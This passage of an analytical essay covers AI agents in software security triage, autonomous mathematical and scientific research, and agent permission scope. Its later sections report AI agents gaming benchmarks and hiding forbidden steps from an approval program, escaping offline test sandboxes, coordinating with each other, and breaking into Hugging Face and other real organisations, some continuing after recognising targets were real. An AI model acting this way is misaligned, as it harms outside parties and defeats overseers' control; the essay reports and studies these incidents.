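Comparing OSS-Fuzz with syzbot is fairer. Both are fuzzing systems, and their figures count fixes within 90 days and date from before language models found many bugs. OSS-Fuzz tests projects that have joined it, and they fixed 71% of its reports, whereas Linux kernel developers fixed 26% of syzbot's. The kernel is unusual software, so this comparison isn't perfect either, but it shows that its maintainers were leaving most of the many automatic reports they received unfixed after 90 days, years before agents arrived.

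Maintainers then have to release the fix. Curl's team confirmed the HTTP/2 flaw within hours and cut two weeks from its release schedule, but the new version still came out 29 days after the report. Stenberg didn't want to rush and break something else. Fixes for less serious flaws normally wait for the next planned release, which can be two months away.

Installation is the weakest part of the argument. In 2026, a scanner at a large US power infrastructure company flagged several known vulnerabilities in an old copy of curl's library on a Windows computer, and staff asked Stenberg to update it. He had to refuse because thousands of Windows programs include their own copies of the library, each built differently, and replacing one with a newer version would most likely crash the program that depends on it. Only that program's maker can safely update the library, so the company first had to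 find out which program the copy belonged to.

Lbath and colleagues cite several measurements of the delay in installing patches. In large organisations, a patch for software on people's own computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. Silent automatic updates took 27 days to patch half of a large group of vulnerable machines, while manual updates took 41 days. According to Verizon, organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025.

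Finding more flaws probably makes Chrome safer, because Google has staff to fix them and the browser updates itself. For a small library used inside other people's products, the benefit could take years to reach users, and in the meantime attackers can learn from the published fix where to look.

The argument would be stronger if the supply of flaws were running out, but the evidence on that is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear decline in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. Curl's history suggests caution about predicting when flaws will run out. In October 2025 the team finished working through 809 possible issues from two AI tools, about 15% of which led to fixes. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, thought that they had mostly done the easy ones and that returns were diminishing, but the 81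 vulnerabilities of 2026 came after that.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories, power plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable. They automate the parts they know how to and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator also has to watch the machine and step in when it fails.

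Even a motivated operator can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. When something does go wrong, she has to take over a process she no longer runs from day to day, in unusual conditions and often in a hurry, without the practice that would have kept her skills sharp. Bainbridge points out that the more reliable an automatic system is, the less practice its operators get, so the best systems may need the most investment in training people.

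Software maintainers aren't yet in quite this position. Their problem at the moment is that they have too much to judge. When a batch of 45 reports contains 36 ordinary bugs and only five vulnerabilities, they have a real decision to make about every report and are likely to stay attentive. They can also run a test or come back to a difficult report the next day, which the operator of an overheating reactor can't do.

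Bainbridge's warning may apply more as agents improve. In the OSS Scanner batch, one finding in 45 was backwards. Suppose a later version reduces this to one in 500, and a maintainer reviews ten findings each working day. She would see a dangerous one about every ten weeks, after hundreds of sound ones, and by then she might well be approving them after a glance. A team could test its reviewers by occasionally slipping in a patch it knows is wrong, but that would give them more to review.

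Maintainers could also lose skills. They learn what can go wrong in their code partly by hunting for bugs in it, and they use that knowledge to judge reports. Curl's developers still review every change themselves and use AI reviewers' comments as a supplement. That seems wise, though it saves less time.

The leftover work is also less enjoyable. Triage is repetitive, and strangers decide what arrives and when. In July 2026 curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg writes that they felt relieved within days. They reviewed waiting features, tidied the documentation and remembered why they had liked the job. Agents had taken over the search for flaws, which many security researchers find absorbing, while the maintainers still had to handle the reports.

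### Ways to reduce the load

The July break caused very few problems for curl. No paying customer suffered, several other projects took a break too, and the maintainers would do it again. Stenberg says he can't yet tell whether attackers gained anything from it. A pause doesn't reduce the number of flaws that people find, and he expected some of July's reports to arrive in August.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Anyone can now help to judge a report or improve a fix, and finders can check whether someone has already reported the same flaw. Stenberg concedes that attackers get slightly more time to exploit these flaws and that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share that work. He says curl can't dismiss minor flaws, because if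 it refuses a CVE record for a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and another organisation will issue one.

Owners can also scan their own code. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for this as moderate, because three vendors shipped many times more fixes after they started scanning, but the number of fixes doesn't measure how many flaws remain. When owners scan, the person who reads the finding knows the code and can change it. The owner of the image library could run her agent in a quiet week and stop after six entries. But scanning doesn't end the reports from outside. By May 2026, when the flood of these reports was at its worst, the curl project had already made between 200 and 300 fixes with the help of AI tools.

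Requiring a working proof of vulnerability with every report would have solved much of curl's problem in 2025, because a report of a nonexistent bug can't include one. The requirement would help less now, because Stenberg says that agents' reports often include good working proofs and that his team still spends hours on each one deciding whether the bug puts anyone at risk. Two bounty programmes require proofs, according to Lbath and colleagues, but nobody has measured the effect.

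Including a patch may make a report more useful, and maintainers accept many such patches. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers merged every fix that one agent adapted for older versions of the kernel, and that projects merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme with Trail of Bits. At curl, though, writing the fix was never the slow part, and recognising a subtly wrong patch takes time.

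*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six open-source projects. That is an average of 16 or 17 reports per project, which a small team could get through in a few weeks. The work of checking moved from volunteers to two large companies that can afford it. The discarded findings might include something serious, and the number of reports alone doesn't show whether they do. The number of the 99 reported problems that the projects fix would be a better measure of success than the number of findings the filter removed.

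Anthropic's OSS Scanner differs from unsolicited reporting because maintainers choose to take part. Stenberg entered the 45 findings into curl's tracker over several days to lessen the impact, and he can leave the programme if they aren't worth the trouble. The service has also found curl's most serious flaw in years. If it sent only the findings it rated medium or higher, the team would have had one report to read in November instead of 45, but would have missed four of the five real vulnerabilities. The maintainers rated that one finding low as well. It might be better to keep the full list and label most of it as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers could fix at any time.

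**Stenberg asks most directly for money.** He wants companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers. Lbath and colleagues advise bounty programmes and funders to spend more on review, patches and fixes for older versions than on further findings, though they present this as their own deduction. Someone paid to triage reports could reproduce each problem, remove duplicates and rewrite a 400-line report as a paragraph. But deciding whether a flaw matters to curl's users still requires somebody who knows curl, and training a new person to do that takes time. Patch the Planet already pays engineers to check every finding first, yet maintainers had fixed only 24% of its reports by November, perhaps because many were recent.

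It is also unclear who would pay. During the July break, curl promised to keep helping customers with support contracts. This gave worried companies a reason to buy one, but none did.

Governments and large companies have started larger projects to get vulnerabilities patched. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme meant to lead to a national clearinghouse that receives reports of vulnerabilities and gets them patched, for open-source software and critical infrastructure companies in the United States. Infosecurity Magazine counts at least five industry projects with similar aims, all announced within about two months. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to theirs. The Linux Foundation plans to set up a shared team under its project, Akrites, to respond to flaws in open-source packages.

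A single clearinghouse could address Torvalds's complaint. If every finder reported to the same place, its staff could merge ten copies of a report before a maintainer saw any of them. With six clearinghouses, a maintainer may receive reports of the same flaw from all six unless they share their lists. Akrites hopes to collect findings from the others.

Some of these projects also help their members first. In Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, members pool the flaws they find. Chainguard patches the flaws privately and gives members the repaired software before the flaws become public. The volunteer who wrote the code and users outside the coalition have to wait for the coalition to report the flaw to the project.

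Another approach is to write code with fewer flaws. Lbath and colleagues think the evidence is strongest for memory-safe languages such as Rust, which Bun moved to. On Android, the share of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Curl is written in C, and Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14 of its 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. The team would still have had to deal with the other 67 and all the reports that turned out to be ordinary bugs.

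## Independent scientific research by agents

A curl maintainer who doubts a security report can build curl and run the test that came with it, but repeating the work in a scientific paper may take weeks and won't show whether the question was worth asking. Still, some parts of research are as tedious and as easy to check as anything in a security audit.

### The stages of a project

| Stage | Tedious? | Hazardous? | Checker |
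|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Rarely | No | None at the time, since its value may take years to appear |
| Reading earlier work | Often | No | Good for whether a cited paper supports a claim, poor for papers missed |
| Designing the study | Rarely | No, though a bad design can create hazards later | Mostly expert judgement |
| Running it | Often | Sometimes, in a laboratory or outdoors | Good for whether the code or equipment worked |
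| Analysing the results | Partly | No | Good for the arithmetic, poorer for the choice of method |
| Judging importance | Rarely | No | Expert opinion, which often divides |
| Writing | Partly | No | Good for format and references, poor for exaggerated claims |

Reading and running are the most tedious parts of research, and an agent's work on them is fairly easy to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes the biologist Ilya Finkelstein, who expects AI tools to search areas where students would get too tired or bored to find anything.

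People can mistake an AI's progress at one stage of research, such as finding existing results, for progress at another, such as discovering new ones. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that its label "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers he had missed. The mathematician Terence Tao considers tedious tasks like this literature search the most immediate use of AI in his field.

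### Who chooses the question and who judges the answer

To judge how independent an agent's research was, it is more useful to ask who chose the question and who judged the answer than whether anyone intervened while the agent worked. Companies often call research autonomous because nobody intervened. Four projects from 2026 differed in how they handled choosing the question and judging the answer.

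| Project | Who chose the question | Who judged the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts | OpenAI, or possibly its model in some cases | A proof-checking program for some results, mathematicians for the rest |
| Two machine-learning papers | Researchers who had already studied the question | The same researchers |
| Training methods to make models safer | Researchers, who also chose the tests | Automatic tests |
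| Anthropic's search for enzymes | Biologists chose the enzyme family, agents chose the leads | Biologists |

OpenAI's project is the hardest to classify. Several mathematicians suspect that its model came up with some of the questions it answered, because those questions were so specific or went against what experts believed, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. A model that chooses its own questions is more independent, but it may choose ones that are easy for it and that nobody else needs answered.

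### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people can write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, unless the checker has a bug. Nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof, and few other kinds of research can be checked so reliably.

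The guarantee covers only the theorem as written. Suppose someone asks an agent to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. The formal statement should be that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n for which p + 2 is also prime. If the agent leaves out "greater than n", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every n. Lean would correctly accept a proof of it, but the twin prime conjecture would still be open.

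Even careful people make mistakes when they write formal versions of theorems. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team formalised theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal and reviewed the results by hand. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as stated because the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. A larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements had received 511 corrections of this kind by 2 October 2026.

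Agents are now good at writing the proofs themselves, at least for theorems people have already proved. By the same date, one system, Axiom Prover, had produced Lean-accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems, and no other system had proved any of the remaining ten. Turning a published proof into Lean is slow and tedious for a person, who has to write out even the steps a mathematician would call obvious. This is one of the clearest cases of agents reproducing published work, and Lean is an excellent check on the proofs once somebody has confirmed that the theorem is stated correctly.

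A Lean proof also doesn't show that the theorem is interesting or that the surrounding text describes it fairly. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which includes a test of how well models review mathematical papers, points out that formal checks miss exaggerated claims about what a result means.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to results OpenAI thought worth publishing. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

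OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes exceptions to the standard procedure, including work related to the Riemann hypothesis, for which a person also edited the text.

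OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae later credited outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

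The three withdrawals out of 722 cover only errors that somebody has found. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI referee, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI mathematics preprints. One preprint was about the four-dimensional Kakeya problem, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes. Experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions still held after revision.

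OSVerify also found an error in a draft about another problem, the Manin constant conjecture, after twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had found none. OSVerify was running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the scaffold seems to have mattered more than the model. Because these are cases in which OSVerify succeeded, they don't show how many errors it misses, but they suggest that twelve approvals from AI reviewers can be much weaker evidence than twelve independent opinions.

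Mathematicians disagree about how much the results matter. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that the Riemann result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a Lean proof.

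The writing is also uneven. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Mathematicians learn very little from a correct proof that no expert can follow, even though it settles the question. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, tries to recover what mathematicians could learn from the manuscripts by extracting possible new techniques from 38 of the 372 families, leaving the techniques' validity and novelty for later study.

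Credit is also in dispute. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on it, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. More than two dozen Fields medalists then signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.

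An independent panel of mathematicians has since urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, and avoid using results as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI consulted the panel about the October release but did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether a person gave the model a useful hint, either their own or one they had read in someone else's work.

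### Two rejected papers in machine learning

Machine learning has no equivalent of Lean for checking answers to open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied instead on people who had already spent months on the same problem. The team gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the result as a conference referee would. The agents couldn't look up the findings because the papers were not yet online.

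One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data has changed too much for a model that makes predictions from tables. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about technical problems expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

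The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the researchers had first tried, but abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

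Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Another agent reviewed the drafts about 15 times using the conference's criteria and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even though the papers needed better data or a different approach. The AI reviewer may not have been reliable, though, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

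Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own way of answering the question, and were co-authors of the evaluation. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold had nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to one model. Stronger models have appeared since and might do better. Their limits are unlikely to be in the engineering.

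### Agents with a score to raise

Agents have done much better when researchers gave them a numerical score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. These included deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

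Five agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel. Each one read the earlier results, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model, and the agent started again with a fresh session and a file of notes. The cycle could repeat for up to 48 hours. The agents had to write each paper before seeing the score, so they couldn't change the explanation to fit the result.

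For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If an untrained model scores 60% for honesty and a trained one scores 80%, the training method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions (the nth root of the product of n fractions) over three to five benchmarks. A method with fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 has an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't do well by ignoring one of the benchmarks.

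The agents never saw the test questions, and each problem also had one benchmark they didn't know about. The leading method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests. Several scores combined with a hidden test were therefore a much better check than a single score.

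Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted ideas. Agents did no better when they started from a human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and refine their ideas, which is how the agents spent most of their time. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150. If 150 useless methods had random measurement errors with a standard deviation of two points, the best would appear to improve the score by about five points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct contest. They conclude that people should build the benchmarks, agents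 should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

Kirgis and colleagues used the same model as Chen, so the gap between the two studies' results probably has more to do with the task than the model. Chen's agents got a trustworthy score within about an hour of having an idea, while Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when they had enough of it.

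### A disputed enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Its biologists had asked for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a database for 21 hours and chose 20 candidates from more than 200,000 genes, a job that Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or months.

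One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a stretch of DNA, repeating in units about 200 letters long, beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, also contains repeated DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an ordinary search program would miss such a pattern because it finds only the features its designers specified. Usually an expert has to look through the sequences for anything unexpected.

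People carried out all the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The experiments showed that the viruses use the repeated DNA when they infect bacteria. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and independent scientists have not reviewed the preprint.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He had shared drafts of his dissertation and analyses with Claude through a private account. He thinks information about his work may have reached the model through training, but he finds it more plausible that Anthropic's biologists brought more knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" suggests. He doesn't claim that Anthropic took his work deliberately.

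Yoon and colleagues have transcripts in which Claude reads the DNA sequences and recognises the repeats, which is good evidence that the agent noticed them itself. But a transcript can't show what was in the model's training data, or why the biologists chose this family of enzymes. Searching the training data for Mestre's drafts would help settle the first question. Four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Finkelstein, and their choice of where to look may have contributed a great deal to the finding.

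Both groups may well have found the system independently. Anthropic's chief executive said a team at Stanford had separately described a similar but distinct system. Still, a doctoral student loses credit if a company announces the finding first, however the company arrived at it. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished results to these tools.

Physical experiments are still a bottleneck. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier projects in which agents planned and carried out chemical syntheses. They also cite projects in which laboratory tests confirmed drug candidates and protein designs that AI systems had proposed. A machine that handles toxic chemicals could make the work less dangerous as well as less tedious. But Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, says robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does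 almost by instinct.

### Invented, selected and leaked results

Models can write convincing proofs that are wrong. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two survived expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI tried an internal model and thought at least six of its solutions were probably right, but mathematicians soon saw possible gaps in at least one of those. Models have improved a lot since then, but readers still can't judge an unchecked proof by how confident it sounds.

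Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every reported result is genuine. Repeated attempts help a bug hunter because a crash shows which one succeeded. In research, if an agent runs 20 analyses of data that contain no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one will look like a discovery is 64%. A paper that describes only that analysis will seem sound. The number of attempts is therefore part of the evidence, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

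Some agents also break the rules. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their agents' runs and excluded 2.4%, or about 38, for cheating. That rate covers only the cheating that the monitors detected. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the program that approved their code. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues examined their agents' code and model calls and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted.

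A leaked answer is harder to detect, because the agent may produce a correct result without breaking any rule. First Proof encrypted its solutions, Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers, and Chen and colleagues used the operating system to keep the hidden benchmark away from their agents. These precautions work for a test with a known answer. In real research, nobody knows the answer or what to hide beforehand, and a finding may turn out to have been in somebody's private draft.

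### More papers than reviewers

In 2025, researchers posted 284,486 new papers on arXiv, a website for papers that journals may not have reviewed yet. *K2-Horizon* reports that this was 53% more than three years earlier, and that the number posted from January to September 2026 was 30% higher than in the same months of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 370,000. Language models helped to write a measurable share of recent papers, but the increase also has other causes, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

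Like software maintainers, referees are mostly unpaid. Papers have become easier to write, but referees can't read them any faster. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, checking them all would take more than 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. A difficult proof would probably take far longer than 20 hours.

Peer review was inconsistent before agents could write papers. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee. For example, if each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and only 125 are on both lists, each rejects half of the papers the other accepted, and they disagree on 250 papers, a quarter of the total.

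A company can benefit from this inconsistency, deliberately or not, by submitting many papers and announcing only the ones that are accepted. In 2025, the AI company Sakana submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Readers could interpret that result because they knew about all three papers, but they would learn very little from an acceptance if the company might also have had 50 papers rejected.

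AI referees could do some of the reviewing, and the OSVerify cases show they can find errors people missed. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewing tools. If authors can try several AI referees and quote the most lenient one, editors will need to choose the referee themselves.

### Replication and prediction as checkers

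An optimist could reply that science doesn't depend on referees alone. Other researchers can repeat a study, or use its conclusion to predict something nobody has measured and then measure it. Agents could do much of this checking. CORE-Bench, one of the benchmarks Kirgis and colleagues list, asks agents to reproduce published computational studies from the original code and data. People often find such work tedious and get little credit for it, but the results are fairly easy to check against the numbers in the paper.

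This reply is convincing when the work is easy to repeat and the claim is precise. Anyone with a computer can rerun a Lean proof. The hidden benchmark used by Chen and colleagues is a good example of testing a prediction. If a training method really makes a model less deceptive, it should also work on a test that nobody was optimizing for, and it did.

Replication is much less useful when the mistake is in the reasoning. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote a script to reproduce every result in its rejected paper. Another researcher could run it, get the same numbers and still have no reason to accept the conclusion. Agents may also repeat each other's mistakes, as the twelve failed checks of the Manin draft suggest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on questions with no clear test could contain systematic errors that neither people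 nor agents notice. If the research was meant to show that an AI system is safe, people could trust the system because every reviewer made the same mistake.

In biology, testing predictions is a good way to check an agent's findings, but it is slow. Anthropic says its first experiments suggest that the new enzyme system may be programmable, as CRISPR is. If so, changing the repeated DNA should change what the system does, and another laboratory could test that without trusting Claude or Anthropic. That laboratory would have to grow the bacteria, infect them and measure the result. A laboratory that can test ten candidates a year gains little from an agent that proposes a thousand, unless the agent can also tell which ten are worth testing.

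## Permission to act and harm to outsiders

An agent's scope, meaning what it has permission to touch and do, is separate from its reliability and the correctness of its results. An agent can find a real flaw on every attempt in a system it had no right to enter, so confirming the flaw doesn't show whether the agent had permission to act as it did.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test, which took impressive skill but which nobody had asked them to do. Lbath and colleagues give this incident as their main evidence for agents at A5, the level at which agents choose their own targets.

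### When the evidence is on someone else's server

Suppose the image library downloads colour profiles from a supplier's server. These small files describe how a screen should show colours. The owner's agent discovers that a malformed profile crashes the decoder. An attacker could use this only if a stranger can get such a profile onto the supplier's server, and the quickest way to find out is to try it.

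If the agent tries and succeeds, its report will be correct and backed by excellent evidence, but it will also have put a dangerous file on a server that other customers use. The library's owner couldn't have authorised that, because the server isn't hers.

A human tester normally works under a contract that lists the systems she may test, the methods she may use, the dates and a person to call. When her investigation led to the supplier, she would stop and tell her client, who could ask the supplier for permission. If the supplier refused, her report would describe the crash and explain that she couldn't confirm whether outsiders could cause it. The client would get a weaker report, but she wouldn't have broken into the supplier's systems.

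A human security tester has personal reasons to stop where her permission ends, because unauthorised access is a crime in many countries and she could lose her clients. An agent faces neither risk, so its limits have to come from its instructions, its training and the barriers around it.

*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) advises organisations to settle rules of engagement and testing agreements for agents too. Czarniak, who works for Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, also recommends giving each agent temporary credentials that work only for the code under review. Such credentials wouldn't stop the library's agent from uploading a file to a server that accepts files from anyone, but cutting off its internet access would.

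The limits of an audit's scope can be unclear. The agent can presumably read the supplier's published code if it is in the library's folder. But if an old test file in that folder contains a password for the supplier's server, finding the password doesn't give the agent permission to use it. A professional tester would know the difference, but an agent told to "audit this library" has to work it out.

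### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Some then searched other companies' computers for answers to the test.

The main victim was Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. The agents had also entered an application belonging to a customer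 of the cloud company Modal and taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. Managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise what the messages meant. They had the affected service repaired, and testing resumed. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

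The test also gave the agents no good way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Many agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores.

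Some of the agents recognised that they were out of bounds, but that didn't reliably stop them. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. In each test, the model had to find a secret on a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. The instructions set no limits on where the model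 could look.

In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the target was real, but this didn't make it stop.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. The model had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. In the last run, an unreleased research model broke into a third organisation, worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations,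 and neither had noticed the intrusion.

At first, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, it blamed both its operations and the models in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It now thinks that the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and that the models were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later view fits the facts better, since Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising a real company.

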